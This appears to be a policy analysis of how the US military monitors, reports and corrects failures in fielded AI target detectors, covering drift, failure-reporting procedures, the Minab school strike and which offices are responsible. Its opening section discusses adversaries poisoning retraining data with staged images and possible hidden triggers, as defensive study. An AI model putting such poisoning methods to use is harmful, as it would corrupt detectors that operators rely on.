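Better filtering cannot solve data poisoning in general. Hu and Duan prove that if an attacker keeps poisoning a fixed proportion of updates and shifts the data in a consistent direction, the training methods they study cannot guarantee convergence. The false changes become statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Their proof assumes a worst case, in which the attacker knows the current model and data, but anyone who has only the images has the same problem telling false changes from real ones. The National Academies call the risk "an inherent trade-off" of retraining on data that includes an adversary's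 input.

One response is to hold unusual images for review instead of deleting them. The strict filter would hold 1,270 images, which would take about 21 hours to review at a minute each. If reviewers restored 90 percent of the netting images and mistakenly restored 10 percent of the staged ones, the training set would have 736 netting images and 38 staged ones, so the attack would fail. But if they missed 86 percent of the staged images, as the professional annotators did with subtle poisons, 175 would remain and the attack would work. Reviewers therefore need evidence from outside the image, such as a second sensor or a report that the vehicle fired. The enemy can still waste their time. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that false novelty uses up scarce labelling effort even when experts recognise it.

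Another response is to wait before retraining, since Korycki and Krawczyk expect real changes to become more common over time and attacks to be periodic and smaller. That pattern is less certain in war, where an enemy can keep up a deception for months and change a real disguise within weeks.

Developers can also train one version with the unusual images and one without, then test both on the protected set and on friendly vehicles under copied netting. If the version trained with the images finds more netted vehicles and does no worse elsewhere, the images have probably helped, although a hidden trigger could remain. Running the old model alongside the new one gives some protection if the new one stops detecting a class of object, because operators can check anything that only one model detects, but they would also have to clear false alarms from both.

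These checks take time. In the earlier example of an enemy that changes its covers every 30 days, a force that noticed the change after 2 days and retrained in 7 had a degraded model for 9 days. Three days of checks would extend that to 12. The delay is worth accepting if a poisoned version could do more harm than three extra days with the old model. Hershkovitz advises those responsible for such systems to assume that some poisoning will occur.

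## Reporting failures and correcting them

Operators see wrong outputs whether the cause is ordinary drift or poisoned data. Someone then has to record the errors, find the cause and choose a remedy. For hardware, the US military does this with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). The Navy issued a standard for it in 1985. The Department of Defense handbook *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (1995) replaced that standard, and a 2019 notice confirmed that the handbook was valid.

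### How the system works for hardware

*MIL-HDBK-338B*, a Department of Defense handbook on the reliability of electronic equipment, divides the process of reporting and correcting a failure, such as a radio going dead in the cold, into 14 steps. These steps fall into six stages.

1. Report: the operator writes down where and when the radio failed, its part, serial and model numbers, the symptoms, the conditions and the operator's own name.
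2. Verify: technicians make the radio fail again, then replace the suspected part, here the power supply, with one that they know works. If the radio recovers, they test the old power supply to check that it really is faulty.
3. Analyse: engineers find a cracked solder joint, search old records for similar failures and trace the crack to the way the factory cools its circuit boards.
4. Correct: a team from several disciplines chooses a remedy, such as slower cooling, and fits the test radio with a power supply made that way.
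5. Confirm: technicians test the radio in the cold again. If it works, the factory changes every radio.
6. Close: managers agree that the remedy is adequate and close the record.

Managers can reopen a closed record if the fault returns, according to the Reliability Analysis Center's *A Primer for DoD Reliability, Maintainability, Safety and Logistics Standards* (1992). The primer also warns that opening or discarding a failed item too early loses evidence. For a model, the equivalent evidence is the recording, the model version and the settings, which a crew destroys if it wipes its drives after a flight.

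### Where machine learning breaks the assumptions

MIL-HDBK-338B calls for an investigation of every failure, however rare or minor. But a detector with 90 percent precision that draws 1,000 bounding boxes a day produces 100 false alarms daily, or 36,500 a year. Investigating each one would be impossible, and most investigations would show only that the model was as accurate as testers expected.

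A fault may also fail to recur. A detector normally gives the same output if engineers rerun the same version on the same frame, so they can verify an error if they have the recording. Without the recording, they might fly over the same place the next day, in different light, and see nothing wrong. A hardware fault that nobody can reproduce may have been a mistaken report, but a model's error may depend on conditions that have passed.

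When a drone's AI model makes an error, there is often no broken part. Replacing the drone's computer with another that runs the same model would reproduce the error. Engineers can still use swap tests to find the cause, but they have to swap data and model versions as well as equipment.

| What engineers swap | Likely cause if the error disappears |
|---|---|
| Another drone's camera, same scene | Dirty lens or wrong camera settings |
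| Previous model version, same recording | The latest update |
| Recording from before the weather changed | The new conditions |
| Original recording instead of the transmitted copy | Compression or a fault in the data link |

Similar symptoms can need different responses, depending on their cause. Leest and colleagues, in their review of monitoring, describe an alert that goes off when younger shoppers seem to stop visiting a website. If an advertising campaign has temporarily brought in more older shoppers, engineers can wait. If a competitor has changed younger shoppers' behaviour, they need to retrain the model. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, they need to repair the data feed, because retraining would fit the model to corrupted data.

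Finally, correcting one error in a model can cause others. Engineers can usually fit a stronger solder joint without affecting the radio's antenna, but retraining changes parameters that a model uses for every image. The Dutch camouflage experiment showed a similar trade-off. Making the change to every unit, the last step in correcting hardware, is therefore risky for a model.

### What counts as a reportable failure

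A force needs a definition that ignores expected errors but catches drift and disasters. One workable rule is to report:

- a pattern of errors, under conditions that the report describes, that exceeds an agreed rate by more than chance would explain
- any single error that had grave consequences, or would have had them if nobody had caught it.

Suppose the agreed limit is 10 percent false alarms, and reviewers check 200 detections from one area each week. A model at the limit would average 20 false alarms, so reviewers might file a report only at 30 or more. A model with a true rate of 20 percent would then trigger a report about 97 percent of the time, and a model exactly at the limit would trigger one less than 2 percent of the time. A force that checked 50 combinations of area and target type every week would still get nearly one needless report a week if the model were at the limit in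 all of them. The force also needs a similar rule for missed vehicles, based on searches of footage where the model found nothing.

The second part of the rule requires a list of events that commanders agree on before fielding. It might include harm to civilians or friendly forces, a protected site on a target list and a missile that the system failed to warn about. Near misses belong on the list because luck often decides whether an error does harm. If the software proposes a school as a target, its error is the same whether or not an analyst happens to recognise the school.

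Even with this definition, a large force could receive more reports than its managers can read. The Reliability Analysis Center suggests a monthly summary of the ten most significant failures, with the status of each correction.

### One record from report to closure

The record below follows a false-alarm problem in the vehicle detector through all six stages.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | 14 January, eastern valley, model version 7, fresh snow. Operators rejected 60 of 200 boxes, many of them on boulders. The agreed limit is 10 percent. |
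| Verify | Version 7 draws the same boxes on the stored frames. Blind reviewers find that 56 were false alarms and 4 were real trucks. |
| Analyse | Three drones show the same error, so a dirty lens is unlikely. Only 9 percent of boxes were wrong before the snow. The training set has almost no snowy boulders. |
| Correct | Restrict use at once, return to version 6 in this valley after a day, and retrain. |
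| Confirm | Version 8 is wrong on 17 of 200 boxes in new snowy footage and does no worse on older tests. |
| Close | After two weeks of use, 18 of another 200 boxes are wrong. Reopen if the rate passes the limit again. |

To choose a correction, engineers tested each option on the same stored footage, which they had kept out of training. Analysts searched all the footage and found 180 real vehicles.

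| Correction | Vehicles found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 56 | 72% | 80% | None |
| Higher threshold | 108 | 12 | 90% | 60% | 1 hour |
| No use in snow | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 1 hour |
| Return to version 6 | 126 | 14 | 90% | 70% | 1 day |
| Retrain (version 8) | 150 | 15 | 91% | 83% | 10 days |

Raising the threshold works best when wrong detections have clearly lower scores than correct ones. Here many boulders scored as high as trucks, so a threshold strict enough to meet the limit would miss 36 real vehicles. Raising the threshold would still be the better choice if commanders had no older version to return to.

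Restricting a system's use suits a fault that users can recognise in advance, even if nobody knows the cause. If a detector performs poorly in snow, operators can see the snow, switch the detector off for the day and search the footage themselves. A restriction would work badly against a new disguise, because operators may not know which vehicles have it.

Returning to an earlier version makes sense if it does better on current data. Version 6 meets the limit and finds 18 more vehicles than version 7 would with a higher threshold. But if version 7 was introduced because version 6 missed tanks under a new kind of netting in the south, units there should keep version 7. The force then has to run both versions for ten days and label its logs by version.

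Retraining gives the best result in this example, but it takes the longest, and the snow may melt before version 8 is ready. If no option is worthwhile, managers can accept the error, but the Reliability Analysis Center advises them to record why.

The primer's procedure lets managers close a record once they have a sound remedy and a plan for introducing it. If the record concerns a model, they should wait for field results, because the new version may fail in ways that no stored footage shows. Version 8 was wrong on 35 of 400 boxes in the two checks, or about 9 percent, but its true error rate could be as high as 12 percent. Even 12 percent is clearly better than 28 percent, but even these results do not prove that the model meets the limit.

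### Tracking whether failures are becoming rarer

Engineers also look at the whole series of failures to see whether their corrections are working. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* describes a widely used method that Larry Crow developed at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. It fits a power law to the running total:

N(t) = λtᵝ

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, λ sets the scale and β shows the trend. If β is below 1, failures are becoming less frequent. If it is above 1, they are becoming more frequent. Two counts are enough for a rough estimate, because λ cancels out:

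β = ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(t₂/t₁)

Suppose a detector has 40 failures by 100 hours of use. The table shows three possible totals at 400 hours.

| | 100 failures | 160 failures | 250 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Failures per hour at 100 hours | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Failures per hour at 400 hours | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Expected total by 800 hours | 158 | 320 | 625 |

The hourly rates are the slope of the curve, βN(t)/t. If engineers had the times of all 100 failures instead of two totals, they could estimate the first β to within about 0.13.

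A trend in the failure count may have nothing to do with the model. Suppose the detector with 250 failures moved to a busier area after 100 hours and then examined twice as many candidates per hour. Its last 300 hours equal 600 of the earlier ones in work, so t₂ should be 700 instead of 400. β is then 0.94, and the apparent decline disappears. Counting candidates instead of hours corrects for the amount of work but not its difficulty, so engineers would still need separate curves for open ground and woodland.

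Changes in reporting can be just as misleading. Suppose failures continue at 0.4 an hour, for a total of 160 by 400 hours. If operators report all of the first 40 but only half of the next 120, the record shows 100 failures and β falls to 0.66. Managers would think the system had improved when operators had only lost interest in filling in forms. A new button that made reporting easier could make the system appear to be getting worse.

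ReliaSoft notes that the model is designed for use within a single test phase. A new AI version, theatre or season should therefore start a new curve. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) requires that tests used for planning reflect the intended missions. It also notes that reliability often falls significantly between developmental and operational testing, when failures appear that the earlier tests did not produce.

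The handbook gives a formula for the highest reliability that corrections can achieve:

R_max = R₀^(1 − md)

where R₀ is the initial chance of success, m is the share of the failure risk that engineers intend to address and d is the average share of that risk that a fix removes. If a system succeeds 90 percent of the time, engineers address 80 percent of the risk and each fix removes 70 percent of its part, the limit is 0.90^0.44, or about 95.5 percent. More testing cannot raise it. For a retrained model even this limit is optimistic, because the formula assumes that fixes create no new kinds of failure.

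### How many failures go unreported

MIL-HDBK-338B warns that field data are usually incomplete. It adds that the services built their maintenance databases mainly to manage maintenance, so the databases alone cannot show how reliable equipment is in the field.

Voluntary reporting can miss nearly all failures. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals had reported less than 1 percent of their medical device problems to the Food and Drug Administration. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices. A broken pump is easier to notice than a vehicle that a detector missed, so voluntary reports of a model's failures may be even less complete.

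US aviation encourages reports by protecting the people who make them. Pilots and controllers can describe a mistake to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. A force could give operators similar protection when they admit to accepting a wrong detection. This would bring in more descriptions of what went wrong, but the number of reports would still depend on operators choosing to write them.

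Random audits can measure what share of errors operators report. If reviewers find 50 reportable errors in randomly chosen recordings and operators had reported 10 of them, the reporting rate is about 20 percent. Repeating the audit each month would show whether a change in the number of reports came from the model or from the people using it.

### Finding the cause of the Minab school strike

In the snow example, engineers can rerun the model and compare versions. The US strike on the school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 is much harder to analyse because it involved old intelligence, several computer systems and many people. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths, fewer than some early reports gave.

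The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, an official told the Associated Press (2026). By March, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Establishing the cause has taken far longer. The Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. The formal investigation was still unpublished in late October.

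The first accounts of the Iran school strike mostly blamed people and old data. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data may have led to the strike, and Just Security traces the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and human error was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

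Later reports suggest that better information was available. In July three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings in the military's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators also found that an analyst's note had been missed and that systems did not exchange data.

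The fullest account appeared in September. Pentagon investigators blamed the attack on an Iranian primary school on flawed intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of a US news report. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, cites Bloomberg for the findings. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the site. US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

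The July and September accounts seem to conflict, since staff can hardly have ignored alerts they were still expecting. The accounts may describe different software or different people. Both rest largely on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not released the findings that would resolve the conflict.

Each possible cause calls for a different correction, and none clearly explains the strike alone.

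| Possible cause | Why it may not be the only one | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated target record | Newer information existed elsewhere | Update the record and others of the same age |
| Analyst's note in a separate system | Commercial images also showed the change | Connect the databases |
| Ignored warnings | Staff might not have found the note even if they had checked | Block old targets until someone rechecks them |
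| Overreliance on Maven | Staff could have compared images themselves | Add a check for old data, and tell users what the software does not check |
| Error by an AI model | The model may have used the old record correctly | Retrain only if the model was wrong about the data it received |

EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. It also quotes retired general David Petraeus as believing that a human made the final decision. Both accounts could be true. Even if Maven did recommend the site, that would not show which component produced the recommendation or whether that component made an error.

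Cullen (2026), in *Rules of engagement*, suggests that the AI may instead have worked as intended and that the United States may have accepted a high risk to civilians to hit an important target. Cullen offers no direct evidence for this and acknowledges the reports of outdated databases. The investigators' reported findings suggest that the site was misidentified. Still, people decide how much risk to civilians a targeting system may accept, so an investigation that looked only for software faults would miss an error in that decision.

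Ordinary accuracy monitoring might not have detected the problem. If Maven received a record that listed the site as military and then ranked the site as a military target, a test against the same record would score that output as correct. Retraining on that record would not fix the error. To tell a model error from a data error, investigators would need the target record as it stood that day, the software version, its recommendation, every alert it displayed and the name of whoever dismissed each one.

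## Who is responsible for monitoring in the US military

An alarm about a fielded model leads to a correction only if some office has the duty, money and legal rights to act on it. In the US military, several offices share these. The main rule is DoD Manual 5000.101, which has governed operational testing of AI-enabled systems since December 2024. It requires programmes to plan for monitoring, but it does not make any one office responsible for monitoring a fielded model from day to day.

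### What Manual 5000.101 requires

Most of the duties fall on programme managers, who each run the purchase and upkeep of one system, and on operational test agencies, which belong to the military services but are independent of the programme managers. Above them, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees testing for selected programmes. The table lists the duties that the Department of Defense sets for the period after fielding.

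| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Programme manager | Plan the system's upkeep, set the criteria that trigger new tests and reports, and give testers the training data and model specifications |
| Authors of the test strategy | Include a monitoring plan for changes in design or environment, and list the measures that testers must recheck during use |
| Operational test agencies | Enable timely detection of data drift, support alerts and a return to earlier versions, and document unexpected outcomes |
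| DOT&E | Approve any exceptions for systems on its oversight list |

"Data drift" here corresponds to distribution shift. The duties are loosely worded. A test agency could satisfy the requirement to "enable" detection by checking that the software logs its inputs, even if nobody reads the logs. Programme managers must consider whether a supply of fresh data for updates is feasible, but they do not have to build one.

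The manual also sets no accuracy limit and no schedule for checks. A programme manager could comply by requiring a new test whenever precision falls by 5 points in 300 checked detections, or simply "after a significant change in performance". A unit in the field could act only on the first instruction, because the second doesn't define a significant change.

The manual covers detectors like Project Maven's but excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department intends to add both when test procedures mature. Until then, an analyst using Maven Smart System may see a detector's box and a language model's summary on the same screen, but the manual's monitoring duties apply only to the detector.

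These rules still appear to be in force. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of manuals, shows no change to Manual 5000.101, although it includes changes to other manuals as late as July 2026. The parent rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), also seems to be in force, since the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no replacement for it up to April 2026.

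### The other offices

The Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO) writes the department's AI policy and issues testing methods. The services and agencies are mostly responsible for carrying these out. *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes this split. One division of the CDAO's office is tasked with building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, but it supports other organisations' programmes, which remain responsible for their own models.

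Developmental testers look for faults while a system is being built. They work under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who approves the developmental test strategies of some of the largest programmes and advises on others. The testers' results are the baseline for later monitoring.

The services buy most systems and run the test agencies. Combatant commands, such as US Central Command, use the systems in operations and see the failures first. The manual applies to them as parts of the department, but it assigns its detailed duties to acquisition officials and testers. Most combatant commands have few of either because they buy few systems themselves. Contractors often know the model best, but they only have to give the government what their contracts require.

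The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has had a larger role in computer vision than in other kinds of AI. It managed the whole development pipeline for Maven's vision models, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*. In 2024 the agency announced a pilot program to assess how robust and reliable such models are, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (GEOINT is intelligence from imagery and maps). Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said a shared evaluation framework would show where models needed improvement. He hoped the whole Defense Department would eventually use the same standards.

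Accreditation could help with monitoring by giving different suppliers' detectors comparable baseline scores, but it measures a model's performance only at the time of testing. A detector accredited on summer footage could keep its certificate while missing half the vehicles in snow, unless the certificate expires or depends on continued checks. The announcement of the pilot didn't mention expiry or continued checks.

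Responsibility for Maven has also shifted. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that by May 2026 the CDAO was running Maven Smart System and turning it into a department-wide programme of record. A programme of record normally has its own budget line and a named manager, so the change should make it clearer who must write the monitoring plan. Stanley did not say who is now responsible for the accuracy of the detectors that feed the software. If NGA still manages the models while the CDAO manages the software that displays their output, each could reasonably expect the other to notice a fall in recall.

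### Which duties are binding

The word "guidance" covers documents of very different force. The table sorts the main ones.

| Document | Force | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law on operational testing | Binding | Congress |
| Manual 5000.101 and its parent instruction | Binding within the department | DOT&E for listed systems, and probably the Barrier Removal Board |
| January 2026 AI strategy | Order from the Secretary of Defense | The Secretary or the President |
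| Developmental testing guidebook | Advice | Any programme |
| Responsible AI Toolkit | Advice, though the manual refers to it | Any programme, for most of its contents |

The Responsible AI Toolkit is a set of methods for applying the department's five ethical principles for AI, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Test strategies must show that a system follows these principles, and the manual refers testers to the toolkit for details. A programme therefore has to address reliability but can usually choose how to measure it.

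*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials acknowledged AI projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely. The article covers the October audit, for which GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit, reports that nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their own guidance or taken steps to do so. Seven had done the same for oversight activities. It is easier to establish a committee in guidance than to check models regularly, and the survey is too small to show how common either is among the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February 2026.

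### Data rights in contracts

A programme manager cannot monitor a model if its supplier controls the evidence. The manual requires programme managers to make developers' datasets, trained models and the associated rights available to testers. It also tells test organisations to help shape contracts so that the government can see how the developer trained the model.

| What the contract provides | What the government can then do |
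|---|---|
| Scores and outputs in an open format | Run its own drift tests |
| Trained parameters | Rerun old versions on new footage |
| Training data and its descriptions | Check whether snow or a new vehicle was missing |
| Training methods | Work out why a new version behaves differently |
| Permission to modify and share the model | Let another company repair it |

The last row matters most if a supplier leaves. The manual calls for enough access to evaluate the developer's results, but that doesn't include permission to give the model to a competitor. Maven's staff could keep using Google's algorithms after Google withdrew because another company could maintain them. A programme with only the right to run a model would have had to stop updating it or start again.

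Companies can fairly object to revealing their training methods, which may be worth more than the contract. A supplier that has to reveal them might raise its price or decline to bid. A narrower agreement can meet most monitoring needs. For example, the government could hold the field logs and a protected test set, while the company keeps its training code and promises to deliver a repaired version within a set number of days. This works only while the company is willing and able to make the repairs.

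Several recent policies are relevant to this problem but do not settle it. A November 2025 manual sets out how officials should acquire and manage contractor-prepared data, from planning to the period after contract award, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD Updates Policy for Managing Contractor-Prepared Data*. The Department of War strategy of January 2026 requires programme managers to demand modular designs, documented well enough for another company to connect its own components without the main contractor's help. This makes a model easier to replace but does not provide the data needed to judge it. The strategy also requires a standard "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts, but not one on monitoring data.

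Bot Mutiny reports that an Air Force response to GAO's survey said industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that federal agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

### Cuts to the operational test office

Five months after the manual took effect, the office that wrote it lost most of its civilian staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth ordered cuts to functions that an internal review had found redundant, non-essential or not required by law.

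GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 30 authorised civilian posts in June 2025, and its rows for January 2026 add up to 45. The starting number is less clear, because Senator Warren's office (2026) cites GAO for a figure of 126, but the rows of GAO's published table add up to 89 for May 2025. The table may leave out units that the reorganisation abolished. By either count, about half or more of the posts had gone by January 2026, even after some had been restored.

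The office also shortened its oversight list, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, but not by enough to make up for the lost posts. The number of listed programmes per authorised post rose from between two and three before the cuts to almost four in January 2026. GAO found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes, but also that the changes had streamlined some processes.

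In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active programmes on the fast-track "middle tier" pathway, which skips many of the usual purchasing steps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A programme outside the list still has to follow the manual, but DOT&E does not have to approve its test strategy. If that strategy has a vague monitoring plan, DOT&E's staff, who are the most likely to object, may never see it.

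The cuts reduce the number of people who check the services' testing from outside. The services do most of the testing themselves, and the cuts do not directly reduce their number of testers. According to Senator Warren's office, the department also eliminated senior civilian staff whose rank had put the oversight office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Without them, a junior official may find it harder to tell a general that a popular system needs new tests.

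DOT&E relies on a contractor-managed repository for digital test data, and GAO asked whether the department should develop its own. This matters for drift because analysts who suspect that recall has fallen need the original test images and scores to rerun the old test. Without them, analysts can only compare the new recall figure with the one in an old report.

The department argues that a smaller office saves money, while critics expect costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The end of the public reports in August 2026 also makes the dispute harder for outsiders to judge.

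### The orders of 2026

Hegseth's January strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate when they slow rapid experimentation and fielding. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The manual's requirement for a monitoring plan appears to be department policy, not law, so the board could probably waive it to speed up a programme. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

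Hegseth extends his case for speed to testing in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, where he calls barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Slow approval can keep a degraded model in use, but waiving the monitoring plan saves time only at fielding and makes every later fault take longer to find.

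Parts of the strategy could make monitoring easier. The CDAO can order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering within seven days. Every service and combatant command must also name an AI integration lead. These leads must develop AI together with new ways of fighting, but the strategy does not require them to track accuracy.

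The orders leave the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering with a great deal of authority. The CDAO has reported to the under secretary since August 2025, instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary. The under secretary also oversees the developmental testers and runs the Barrier Removal Board. This could settle disputes quickly, since one person can order both the data and the test. But the official responsible for fast adoption can also waive the checks that might slow it. DOT&E is the main counterweight because it is established by law.

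The White House memorandum of June 2026 added assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, to the government's aims for national security AI. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum assigns no office or funding to provide it. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's aims to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). If they do, suppliers might have clearer monitoring duties than the offices that hire them.

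The House and Senate armed services committees' versions of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act both called for cross-functional teams to manage, oversee and assess AI models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

### One alarm and the offices it passes through

Suppose a random audit finds that the vehicle detector's precision has fallen from 90 to 72 percent in one valley, where the enemy has put out a new kind of decoy. A contractor supplied the detector through an Army programme, and a combatant command is using it. The table shows how the alarm is handled, from the unit to the final test.

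| Office | What it can do | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Stop using the detector or check every box | The agreed accuracy limit |
| Combatant command | Warn other units and release footage | Anyone with the duty to do so |
| Programme manager | Order a rollback or a repair | Money outside the yearly plan |
| Contractor | Find the cause and retrain | A contract term that requires it, or clearance to see the footage |
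| Army test agency | Test the new version | Free staff and fresh test images |
| DOT&E | Challenge a weak test plan | The programme's name on its list |
| CDAO | Order data released and alert other programmes | Staff to follow up |

Reporting may first break down between the unit and the programme manager. The manual directs testers to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment, but it does not set out how an operator's complaint should reach them. A good programme will have engineers with the unit, as the 18th Airborne Corps did, but in other programmes the complaint may get no further than a shift log.

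Funding can cause the next delay. Congress provides separate funds for developing, buying and maintaining equipment, and retraining a model resembles both development and maintenance. A programme manager who has budgeted for one update a year may have to find more money, or get permission to move existing funds, before the contractor can start a second.

In a hypothetical case, the unit notices the problem in 2 days and its report takes 3 more to reach the programme manager. A dispute over the footage takes 7 days, a contract change 14, retraining 7 and testing 5. The repaired model arrives after 38 days, by which time an enemy who changes decoys every 30 days has already changed them. Settling data access and contract terms before fielding would cut the total to 17 days, while retraining overnight without those agreements would cut it only to about 32.

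Responsibility for monitoring matters more with Maven Smart System, because restricting its use in one valley may require a decision by the people who run the software for every command. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the system has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones. That removes some gaps between databases but leaves units with fewer alternatives when part of Maven fails.

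### Central, local or independent ownership

A central owner can see patterns that no single unit can. Suppose five units each check 40 detections a week, and 10 percent are normally wrong. A unit raises an alarm at 9 errors, and a central office that pools all 200 checks raises one at 30. Both rules give a false alarm less than 2 percent of the time. The table shows how often each rule would catch two different problems in a given week.

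| Problem | One affected unit | Central office |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise to 20% in all five units | 41% | 97% |
| Errors rise to 30% in one unit only | 89% | 38% |

If a problem affects all five units, at least one would usually notice it, but that unit would probably treat the fault as local while the others carried on. The pooled average hides a problem that occurs in only one place. A central office could check each unit's results separately, but it would then need people who know each area well enough to explain those results.

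The CDAO is the obvious candidate to take central responsibility for monitoring. It can demand data from across the department, and the 2021 memorandum behind it aimed to create an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. But *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts by February 2026. If those three people had to monitor all 378 AI uses, each would have 126. The council through which the CDAO coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and has no charter. The department has accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staff shortage.

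The CDAO also has a conflict of interest, because it runs Maven Smart System and the January strategy ties future funding largely to usage and effect on missions.

Programme offices and units are closer to the evidence than central staff and can act fastest. The programme manager holds the contract and can order a repair. Operators would know, for example, that a detector began to fail when it snowed, and a commander can stop trusting a system's output without asking permission. However, units rotate, and a new unit may accept bad performance as normal. Programme managers also have reason to choose measures that make their system look good, and central staff would struggle to compare results if every programme defined a false alarm differently.

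Regional models would strengthen the case for local responsibility for monitoring. Stanley said the department plans regional computing centres where staff could adapt models to local data, such as data on the equipment found in the Pacific. Pacific and Middle Eastern versions of one detector would soon need separate baselines, and a central office would have twice as many models to understand.

Independent testers have the least reason to hide bad news. Under the manual, they already keep a test dataset that developers never see, so a supplier cannot tune a model to pass. But their traditional process of preparing for a large event, running it and writing a report is slow, and drift can begin as soon as the weather changes. To monitor for drift, they would need access to live data and a permanent budget, but DOT&E has instead been cut. GAO has urged the department to involve testers from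 the start of its acquisition strategies, test in repeated rounds and keep collecting users' views. The department fully agreed with 7 of the 13 recommendations in that audit.

These arguments favour dividing the work, provided that each part has a named owner. The programme manager is best placed to run the monitor and pay for repairs, while the unit is best placed to restrict the model immediately. Independent testers should choose the random audit sample and hold the protected test set, because a programme could manipulate these parts most easily in its own favour. The CDAO could supply common definitions and compare programmes. The existing manual could allow this division with little rewriting, but a programme manager would have to write the names, limits and deadlines into the monitoring plan before the system reached its first unit.
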